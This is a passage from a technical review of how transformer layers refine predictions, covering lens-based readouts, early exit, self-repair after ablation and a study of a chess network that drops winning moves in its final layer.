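Gupta and colleagues ran an experiment that does not rely on the lens. They ran Pythia 6.9B on a sentiment question, to be answered "positive" or "negative", and copied the state at the answer position into a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they copied it after a transition partway through the network, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The transition came at about the layer where, according to the tuned lens, the valid options had filled the top ranks. So the tuned lens correctly showed when the model settles on a set of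 possible answers.

This experiment also tests recovery. The researchers replaced the whole state at the answer position, and the model still returned to the right kind of answer, though not necessarily the correct letter. It could recover because the other positions still held the multiple-choice question, and later attention layers read it again. In this respect, attention acts like input injection, keeping the input available at every step. The model can recover only if enough layers remain after the replacement.

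### How far the prediction settles

Researchers can specify the loss of the decoded prediction in advance. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 XL predict the last word of 330 English idioms and measured this loss with the logit lens. The median loss against the true word fell almost without interruption over the 48 layers, which is consistent with the small negative cosines between updates and the loss gradient in Pythia. It also fell for the idioms that the model ultimately got wrong, although it ended higher for them. The median can fall at every layer even if the loss for individual idioms rises at some layers.

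Brothers and colleagues also suggested that the speed and degree of settling indicate how certain the model is. Their main figure is the loss at the final layer against the model's own top choice, so it doesn't test speed. This loss averaged 0.43 for right answers and 1.91 for wrong ones, which corresponds to probabilities of about 65% and 15%. A randomly chosen right answer had a lower loss than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time. But this loss is the model's ordinary confidence in its output, which can be computed without looking at the intermediate layers.

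A more direct test uses prediction depth, the layer after which the top guess no longer changes. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the tuned lens to five models on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. The probability of the chosen letter rose abruptly at similar layers for right and wrong answers. Wrong answers tended to settle later, but most of the correlations were below 0.3. Belrose and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link with difficulty in Pythia 12B, where predictions tended to settle at later layers for questions the model learned late in training, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across tasks. Prediction depth therefore gives some information about a question's difficulty, but it is a poor way to detect mistakes.

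Gu, Qiao and Luo (2026), in *Detecting the Semantic Fixed Point*, measured how the state itself moves from layer to layer, rather than the prediction decoded from it. In the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, they found large, volatile updates in early layers and then a sharp transition to small updates that point in similar directions. They stop the forward pass once the updates are small and their direction is steady. On question answering and commonsense tasks, this cut computation by 30–35% and kept over 98% of the accuracy.

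The saving shows that the last third of the network adds little to the answers on those tasks. That isn't enough to establish a fixed point, because an ordinary transformer has no single update rule, and small updates in a steady direction could also mean that the state keeps drifting. Updates can shrink relative to the state simply because the state grows. If every layer added a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the current state, the state after 30 layers would have length √30, about 5.5, and the next update would be only 18% as long as the state. The pattern isn't general, either. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring updates partly cancel in most of the model families they tested, including Llama 3.

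Early settling also seems less common in models after Llama 2. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, compared each layer's state and decoded prediction with those of the last layer. In Llama 2 7B the similarity rose early and smoothly. In Llama 3 8B and several Qwen models it stayed fairly low for most of the network and rose sharply near the end, much as Csordás and colleagues had reported for Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Wei and colleagues then tested an exit rule that had access to the final output and stopped as soon as the current prediction was similar enough to it. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, this skipped 4.69% of the layers of Llama 2 7B but only 0.18% for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy falling by about five points at most. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was an exception among the newer models, at 7.26%.

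The skipped share for Llama 2 is far below the saving that Gu and colleagues report for the same model, so these figures depend heavily on the exit rule and the task. Wei and colleagues also decode intermediate states without a fitted map, so the late rise they report could mean that newer models form their prediction in late layers, or that they form it earlier and convert it into output coordinates late.

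### Four stages instead of one estimate

The main alternative to the refinement view is that different parts of the network do different jobs. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers of a Pythia model. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

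They proposed four stages based on these and other measurements, some of which were on Microsoft's Phi models. In the first stage, detokenization, the model joins neighbouring tokens into words and names, and attention goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens. In the second, feature engineering, the model builds up facts and meanings that separate probes can detect, but the logit lens shows very little progress towards the final prediction. The third, prediction ensembling, starts around the middle of the network, where the KL divergence from the final output starts to fall quickly and more and more neurons raise the probability of particular tokens. In the fourth, residual sharpening, which takes place in the last few layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

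For the third stage, "ensembling" means that many neurons contribute to one prediction. Lad and colleagues tested this by using the activity of 32 such neurons to predict whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". Groups of neurons predicted it better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top guess.

As with image classifiers, the deletion results don't distinguish stages from refinement. If two neighbouring layers' corrections depend little on each other, swapping the layers barely changes the sum, while deleting one removes its whole correction. Swapping should therefore do less harm than deleting, whether the two layers refine the same estimate or add unrelated features.

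The two accounts conflict most over the first half of the network. For Pythia models, Belrose and colleagues found that the decoded prediction improved from the early layers on, while Lad and colleagues found hardly any progress there. The difference comes at least partly from how each group decoded the state. The state can gain a lot of information about the next token before that information is in the coordinates that the output matrix reads. The fitted map used by Belrose and colleagues turns this information into a better prediction, while the logit lens used by Lad and colleagues misses it. On this reading, the early layers prepare information for later layers to use, and the improvement in the early predictions comes mainly from the fitted map.

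There is less conflict over what happens within a stage. Lad and colleagues describe the second stage as building features iteratively, and Greff and colleagues claimed refinement only within a stage. But a transformer's state doesn't change size to mark where a stage ends, and Lad and colleagues say that their boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that their averages may hide differences between kinds of token. The evidence counts against the strongest version of the refinement view, in which every layer improves one running guess at the next token. In some Pythia models the prediction becomes less certain in the final layers, but this doesn't count against that version, because reducing overconfidence can lower the loss.

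### Correct answers that later layers overwrite

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found prompts where stopping at an earlier layer improves the prediction, which should not happen if later layers only refine it. They gave models a series of classified examples followed by a new item to classify. In some prompts all the labels were wrong in a consistent way, so that every item of one class carried the label of another. They used the logit lens to measure accuracy after each layer. Accuracy at first rose about equally with correct and wrong labels, but at a critical layer the two diverged and accuracy with wrong labels fell. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on almost all datasets.

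The figures below are average percentage accuracies over 14 tasks, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. The late layers are all layers after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT-2 XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX.

| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers removed | Wrong labels, late attention removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
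| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Only GPT-J shows a large effect at these cut-off points, although some earlier layer did better than the last in all 11 models that Halawi and colleagues tested. In GPT-J, they recovered nearly the whole gain by removing only the late attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer that copy information between positions. They also identified heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between correct and wrong prompts by 38.9% on average and hardly affected the correct ones. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the same rise and fall in BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models.

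The late layers make the prediction less true, but the layers that copy the wrong labels may well lower the expected loss. The training loss measures how well the model predicts the text that actually follows, and after 40 consistently mislabelled examples, the next label is probably wrong too.

Liu (2026) reports a more extreme reversal in *In-Context Fixation*. Liu gave the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B eight examples, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Logit-lens predictions favored "dog" over "cat" in about 100% of cases at layers 9 to 11, but in 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it.

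The comparison prompts, which had balanced labels, cast some doubt on the claim that the middle layers hold the correct answer. They also scored about 100% in those layers, then fell to 49%. The score covers only items whose correct answer is "dog", so if the untuned lens happens to favour "dog" over "cat" at layers 9 to 11, it will score 100% there whatever the model has computed. Liu argues that the same bias would affect both kinds of prompt. If so, the bias doesn't explain the late difference between them, but it could still explain the high scores in the middle layers. Scoring cat descriptions at the same layers would show whether those scores reflect the correct answer or a bias toward "dog".

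The second half of the conclusion has better support. Liu copied the attention outputs of five layers from a run with correct labels into the run with misleading ones, which restored 89% of the lost probability. In Pythia 1B, copying the outputs of three layers restored 98%. Information from the labels thus enters through attention in a few layers and changes the answer. It may replace an existing correct answer or prevent one from forming. Chess puzzles are better for distinguishing these two possibilities, because the best move differs from position to position and an engine can check it.

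### What a settled prediction leaves open

When the decoded prediction stops changing at some layer, the information needed for this token was available by that layer in a form the lens could decode. The state may still be changing, and with the tuned lens it could be changing a lot, because each layer has its own map. If a network rotated its state at every layer, the tuned-lens prediction would stay the same, since each map would undo the rotations up to that point.

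A prediction also reflects only a small part of the state. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream could recover almost everything about the scene, including the colours and number of objects that the question never mentioned. The scores for "yes" and "no" revealed mainly what affected the answer, such as noise in the picture. Many states therefore lead to the same answer, and the state can move among them without visibly affecting the prediction.

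Looking at more of the token scores reveals more about the state. Fedzechkina and colleagues could recover more about the scene as they included more of the top-scoring tokens. In the largest GPT-2, the output matrix turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores, so the complete list of scores would normally determine the normalized state. If every score stopped changing under the logit lens, the state's direction would have to stop changing too. But researchers usually track the top token, or a divergence that depends nearly entirely on a few likely tokens.

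Some of the continuing movement may be useful for later tokens, because their attention layers read the states at earlier positions. A layer that leaves the current prediction unchanged can still add information to the state that the model needs several words later.

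## A chess network that finds the right move and then drops it

Chess puzzles can show more clearly than the cat-and-dog prompts whether a network finds a right answer and then overwrites it, because each puzzle has only one winning first move.

The best-studied chess network is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines. The full engine searches through possible continuations, using this network to suggest which moves to examine first. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives a probability for every legal move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network reaches a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess without search, choosing each move in a single forward pass.

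### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the network works out future moves or relies on patterns in the current position. They used about 22,500 Lichess puzzles that the network solves but a smaller version of it does not. In these puzzles, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player has a strong follow-up.

The researchers changed each position slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that the network no longer favoured the winning move. They then copied the network's internal state for one square from its run on the changed position into its run on the original. Doing this after layer 10 for the square where the follow-up move would land lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the unrelated squares had less than a third of that effect.

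An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting the single attention entry that links these two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple probe could read the follow-up move from the network's state with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a randomly initialized copy of the network.

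These results come from hard tactical positions and concern a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and some evidence that the network considers alternative lines. But the mechanism varies with the type of puzzle. The layer-12 head matters much more when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved than it does otherwise.

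### Reading a move after every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the logit lens to the same network. They had to adapt it because Leela normalizes the state after every addition:

h → Norm(αh + F(h)), with α ≈ 2.34.

The final state is therefore not a plain sum of corrections, and decoding an intermediate state directly would skip all the remaining normalizations. Their version keeps those normalizations and their learned scales but sets the remaining attention and feed-forward outputs to zero. Unlike the tuned lens, it has no fitted parameters. Training a tuned lens would have penalized the disagreements with the final output that they wanted to study.

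They then had the decoded policies play each other from 200 openings, each always playing its top move. On the Elo scale used for the ratings below, a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. The layers are numbered from 0.

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input encoding | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
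| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The rating rises at every layer, so the network passes the test of improving a quantity stated in advance, here playing strength, at least on average over games. But the rise is very uneven. Layers 6 to 10 together add only 89 points, while the last layer adds 598, which gives the full network an expected score of about 97% against the network without that layer. Sandmann and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they let the decoded policies play as bots on Lichess.

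The accuracy of Jenner and colleagues' probe mostly rises up to layer 12, so even during the plateau the middle layers add information about future moves that the policy head can't yet use. An untrained lens can miss such preparation, as it can in language models.

### Better moves, but not the same ones

If each layer refined the previous layer's estimate, the ranking of moves should gradually approach the final ranking. Sandmann and colleagues checked this on 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with the final ranking was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, when it rose sharply. Counting only moves that reached the top five at some layer gave nearly the same result, so the low correlation doesn't come from random order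 among hopeless moves.

The entropy of the policy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, stayed roughly constant, so the layers were mostly reordering the moves rather than concentrating probability on those already ranked highest. Some progress was also gradual. The median probability of the final top move grew fairly steadily before rising more steeply at the end, and a small share of positions settled early.

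Even on puzzles that the network solves, its top move can change several times between layers. In one puzzle, a knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate is the top move after layer 6, at 27%, but a losing queen check overtakes it and reaches 49% at layer 9. The knight move leads again at layer 11, loses the lead to a rook move at layer 12, and finishes at 88%.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right move is on top at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In their main example, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen:

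| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1, with check | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The retreat loses, as does every other move except the capture, according to the engine Stockfish.

Starting from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, the researchers found 8,648 forgotten ones that a smaller network also finds hard, compared with 23,601 equally filtered puzzles that the full network solves. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so the network can follow the winning line if someone else makes the first move. The network's value head, a second output that estimates the chances of winning, rated the position after the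 right move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles.

The winning line gives up material in 87.3% of these puzzles. The filter inflates this figure, because sacrifices are especially hard for the smaller network. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, which allows a fairer comparison, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. The network usually replaces the winning move with a quiet one.

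After the final attention sublayer, 63.4% of forgotten puzzles are still solved, so in these puzzles the change happens in the last feed-forward sublayer, just before the output heads. Few leads would last that long if weak early layers were guessing. Some forgotten puzzles could still be flukes, since the right move needs to lead in only one of fifteen earlier readouts. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined.

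The network can also rank the right move first for a bad reason. In the example, the capture already ranks first after layer 0, which probably reflects little more than a bias toward captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns, though somewhat weaker. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the example, cutting the single attention entry in layer 12 reduced the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

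For a stricter test, Sandmann and colleagues selected 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the network showed signs of look-ahead and still ranked the right move first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the layer-12 entry and a similar one in layer 13 removed the right move from first place in 44.4% of them. Cutting the strongest other entry in each head did so in only 7.5%. So in a good share of these puzzles, the right move led because of look-ahead. In the others, the information may have taken another route, as they suggest, or the move may have led only because it was a check or a capture.

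### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues think the late layers have learned to prefer safe play. To measure this, they used hand-written evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much a move drawn from that layer's policy would change each term on average. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and put less weight on attacking.

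The researchers then tried to weaken the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Using ordinary positions, they calculated which direction in the state would most increase that preference in the final policy. After layer 13, they subtracted a vector in that direction, half as long as the average state, from the state of every square. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or strength.

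The steering does more than remove an override. On the general set it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.5%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129, and it solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. It seems to make the network favour bold moves in general, which helps on puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their directions simply favour captures, checks and sacrifices. Directions that encoded these moves more strongly tended to work better, but the three best safety-related directions worked better than this alone would predict. A preference for safe play is a plausible cause of the forgotten puzzles, but nobody has yet found how the network implements it.

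Steering after layer 2 towards moves that expose the opponent's king worked nearly as well as steering after layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles that this early steering recovered, the probabilities decoded by the lens stayed close to their usual path through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain appeared only in the final layer. The disturbance persisted for about a dozen layers while barely changing the decoded probabilities, so a decoded prediction that returns to its usual path is weak evidence that the state has recovered.

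### Whether the average still refines

A defender of the refinement view can reply that it doesn't require improvement on every position. Jastrzębski and colleagues' argument, for example, requires only that the total loss fall. Sandmann and colleagues collected data that can test this reply directly. Leela's policy is trained to predict how often the engine's search visits each move, so they ran that search on each puzzle to reconstruct the training target, then measured the cross-entropy, which is the training loss, at the last two layers. The bottom row weights the two sets by size.

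| Puzzles | Loss at second-to-last layer | Loss at final layer |
|---|---|---|
| 23,601 solved | 1.03 | 0.52 |
| 8,648 forgotten | 1.72 | 2.22 |
| Both sets together | 1.21 | 0.98 |

The average loss falls, but the last layer moves the right first move to the top in about 5,500 of these puzzles and drops it from the top in about 3,800. The balance must be much better in ordinary games, because the layer adds almost 600 rating points.

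So the reply is correct, but average improvement is a much weaker property than convergence. Suppose a master takes over every position from a club player, ignores the club player's choice and picks a move from scratch. The moves get better on average, and some good ones are lost, but the master has not refined the club player's choices. The low rank correlations suggest that Leela's last layers partly work this way. By contrast, once the averaging rule for √2 produces a guess above √2, later guesses never move further from it.

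The forgotten puzzles also differ from the prompts with wrong labels, where overwriting the true answer may well lower a language model's expected loss. On forgotten puzzles, the search gives the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the last layer usually makes the output worse by the standard used to train the network. These positions probably never came up in training, and a behavior that lowers the loss on other positions can persist even if it makes the output worse on these.

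The full engine usually corrects the mistake. It finds the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when its search is limited to 8 positions, and in 99.1% when the limit is 2,048. The policy network alone can't recover the move because its computation ends after layer 14. A recurrent planner, by contrast, can run for more steps.

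## Self-repair: what later layers do when an earlier part is removed

In the forgotten chess puzzles, later layers lose a right answer, but in other experiments they seem to restore something that a researcher has removed. Such recovery would be strong evidence of convergence because it is the hardest of the three tests to pass by accident. For instance, the network of constants from the square-root example looks convergent until someone changes its state partway through.

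Researchers usually disturb a transformer by ablation, which means replacing one component's output and letting the rest of the forward pass run. The replacement can be zeros, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation). Deleting whole layers is a crude version of the same experiment. It does little harm in many networks, either because later layers compensated or because the deleted correction was too small to matter. Distinguishing these explanations requires two measurements.

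### Direct and total effects

The final state is a sum of corrections, so if the final normalization keeps its usual scale, each token's logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. That term is the component's direct effect, the amount the logit would fall if the component's output were removed and everything else stayed the same. The total effect is the amount the logit falls when the outputs of later components can change as a result.

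Self-repair is the gap between a component's direct effect on the output and its total effect, which is how much removing the component changes the output. If an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the repair is 0.3. In the averaging network for √2, the first block's direct effect is 0.5, but removing it changes the answer by only 0.00245 because the second block then adds 0.5 instead of subtracting 0.08333. In the network of constants, the direct and total effects are both 0.5, so there is no self-repair.

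### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the direct and total effects of removing a layer in a 32-layer, 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. For each prompt, they removed one attention or feed-forward layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token the intact model ranked first. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

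Two responses accounted for the difference. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 raised the same token's logit more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this response the Hydra effect. The second response came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit but lowered it less after an ablation. This response made up more of the effect when the ablated layer was deeper, and almost all of it for ablations at layer 23.

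In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a straight-line fit between the removed layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found "backup" heads and suggested that they were caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would favor parts that can cover for each other. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so it is unclear why it seems to be robust to a kind of damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training steps occasionally break a component, which would have a similar effect to dropout.

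### Repair of single heads

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. Self-repair appeared in every model family they tried, but it was partial on average and very noisy. For the same head, later layers restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the original contribution on others.

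Some of the repair happened where no component could have performed it. In Pythia 1B, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run side by side, so nothing comes after the heads of the last layer except the final normalization. Removing one of those heads still cost less than its direct effect. The normalization divides the state by its size, and removing a head that agrees with the rest of the state makes the state smaller. Dividing by a smaller number raises the logits that remain. If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it,

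change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · (original logit) − (S/S′) · (direct effect).

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale has "repaired" more than half the loss. On the tokens where heads mattered most, this mechanism made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough.

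Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to individual neurons in the late feed-forward layers. These neurons normally cancel some of what an earlier head writes, and they cancel less when the head is removed, which the paper calls anti-erasure. A few neurons account for much of this repair, and they differ between prompts. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active neuron made up for at least 10% of a certain head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

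Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest iterative refinement as a reason for self-repair. On that view, a missing contribution leaves an error that the next capable layer fixes. Their best evidence comes from sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In GPT-2 Small, certain heads copy "Mary" to the output, and later backup heads do so mainly when the first group is missing. When the researchers gave the backup heads the first group's input, the backup heads copied the name too. Some heads also promoted a token less after the researchers added each head's own output to its input, as a refining component should when its contribution is already present.

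But other heads pushed more. Heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, didn't seem to be repaired, and some tasks need several specialised heads working in a fixed order. The normalization result is another reason for caution, because it is a side effect of arithmetic that looks like repair.

### A slope that was there all along

An ablation compares a model with and without a component. These two conditions alone can't show whether a later unit switches on when the component is removed or always responds in proportion to the upstream signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the strength of that signal in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

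They asked four models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the score difference between the two answers. They set the core to various strengths λ. At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at −1 the value from the partner statement, and at 0 the midpoint, which favours neither answer. At each strength they measured how much a later unit contributed to the right answer. The result was close to a straight line:

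contribution = b + gλ.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found that 68 had a slope g reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they opposed the core, and positive for the other 16. The researchers fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and then checked them at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of a unit's range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task also followed a line, all with negative slopes.

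The slope is a property of the intact model. It tended to be steeper for units whose input weights pointed along the direction in which the core writes (a rank correlation of 0.73), and this alignment can be computed from the weights without running the model. On this account, self-repair involves no mechanism that detects the damage or switches on in response to it.

A later part can look like it is repairing a removal even when its response follows a fixed rule. Suppose an upstream part adds 2.0 to a logit, and a later part adds −0.6 times that amount, or −1.2, for a net contribution of 0.8. When a researcher removes the upstream part, the same rule makes the later part add 0. The logit falls by 0.8 instead of 2.0, which looks like 60% repair.

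Here, renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping a neuron's value for its partner's need not shrink the state the way deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues say that their figure doesn't apply to deletions.

The line bends once the signal goes beyond the range that real inputs produce, and almost any smooth curve looks fairly straight over a short range. The researchers also chose units whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere.

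Reduced suppression also explains only part of the repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each source contributed in the Mary-and-John task. When they removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. All other heads and feed-forward layers contributed 0.51, and normalization contributed the rest.

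Repair was also weaker in larger models. When 0.5 logits of direct contribution were removed, Pythia 410M recovered all of it, while Pythia 12B recovered only about a quarter. The smaller model normally suppresses the right name by 1.1 logits and the larger one by 0.2, so the larger model has less suppression to remove. This decline with size would be surprising, at least on this task, if self-repair showed how well a network refines its answers.

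### Whether a fixed opposing gain restores anything

A straight line doesn't rule out convergence, because linear feedback also has a fixed gain. For example, the contraction x → (x + 1)/2 adds ½ − ½x to the state, a line with slope −½, and it never detects a disturbance either. The important difference is the value towards which the line pushes the state.

Compare the later part in the example, which adds −0.6x, with one that adds 0.6(2.0 − x), where 2.0 is the right value for this input:

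| | Opposes the signal: −0.6x | Corrects towards 2.0: 0.6(2.0 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact: upstream part adds | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Intact: later part adds | −1.2 | 0 |
| Intact: result | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Upstream part removed: later part adds | 0 | 1.2 |
| Upstream part removed: result | 0 | 1.2 |
| Loss | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Apparent repair | 60% | 60% |

The two networks have identical slopes, losses and repair percentages, but the first has lost its whole signal, while the second keeps 60% of it. The first rule is a contraction because it brings any two values of x closer together, but its fixed point is zero for every input. It shrinks errors and information by the same factor. To correct towards the right value, the later part must get information about that value by a route that bypasses the damage, such as input injection or attention to earlier positions.

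The offset b in the measurements by Ahmad and colleagues helps separate the two cases. It is a unit's fitted contribution at λ = 0, where the core carries no information about the answer, so a positive offset means that the unit supports the right answer with information from elsewhere. The offset is negative for about two thirds of the 52 opposing units, including the unit with the steepest slope in each model. These units still push against the right answer when the core's signal is gone, so they moderate the model's verdict rather than restore it. They probably also oppose the truth signal carried by other components.

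Most of the positive offsets are tiny, but one Mistral neuron behaves like a real backup. Its fitted line gives a contribution of about 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 when the core is at its midpoint. A unit like this could easily go unnoticed, because an intact run shows only one point on the line, and the contribution there happens to be near zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves a related result, that information about single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish dormant backups from irrelevant parts. Its method therefore ranks components by how much more their removal damages the model once the main components are gone.

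### How small disturbances grow and shrink

Ablations are large changes to single components. For a very small change to the state, a layer's Jacobian gives the effect. This matrix contains the rate at which each coordinate of the next state changes with each coordinate of the current one. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which the layer multiplies small changes along certain directions, or rotating pairs of directions. A change along these directions grows if the eigenvalue's absolute value is larger than 1.

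Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. Early layers mostly rotate disturbances, so the directions they amplify most come out pointing elsewhere. In late layers these directions come out nearly unchanged, which makes the Jacobian close to symmetric. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, Llama's score rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. This is mainly because each block adds a correction to an unchanged copy of its input, and the copy dominates late in the network. The corrections alone never score above about 0.20.

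Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers together shows how a disturbance travels from the first layer to the last. In Llama, the result was concentrated in about seven of 4,096 directions. Training creates this bottleneck. In OLMo, the corresponding number fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it.

A bottleneck shows that disturbances grow unevenly, but all of them may still grow. If a network multiplied disturbances in one direction by 100 and in nine others by 2, the bottleneck measure would be about one direction, even though every disturbance had at least doubled. A bottleneck can look like convergence because most differences between two early states become relatively unimportant by the end.

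The eigenvalues are more informative. If a layer shrank every disturbance to at most a fraction c of its length, its Jacobian averaged over the samples would do the same, and none of the average's eigenvalues could exceed c in absolute value. In the middle layers of Llama, where growth is least common, 17–30% of the eigenvalues exceed 1 in absolute value, so these layers are not contractions. Even if all the eigenvalues were below 1, a layer might not shrink a disturbance immediately. Suppose a layer halves both coordinates of a disturbance and then adds ten times the old second coordinate to the first. Both eigenvalues are ½, but a disturbance of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5). Repeating the layer would eventually shrink the disturbance, but an ordinary network applies each layer only once.

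Fernando and Guitchounts fed each layer a single token's state without the rest of the text, so their measurements leave out any recovery through attention to other positions.

### When a transformer would contract

The differential-equation reading of layers comes with a theorem about when disturbances must die out. Fein-Ashley (2025), in *Flowing Through Layers*, applies it to transformers, assuming that every layer uses the same correction function f and takes a small step s. The theorem needs a one-sided Lipschitz condition, which says that for any two states x and y,

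(f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y) ≤ λ|x − y|².

This constant λ is unrelated to the signal strength above. If λ is negative, the corrections always push the two states towards each other. In the continuous equation, the squared distance between them changes at a rate of 2(f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y), which is at most 2λ times the squared distance. The distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(λt), where t is time.

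Real layers take finite steps. If L is the largest factor by which f can magnify a difference, expanding the square gives

|new distance|² ≤ (1 + 2λs + L²s²) · |old distance|².

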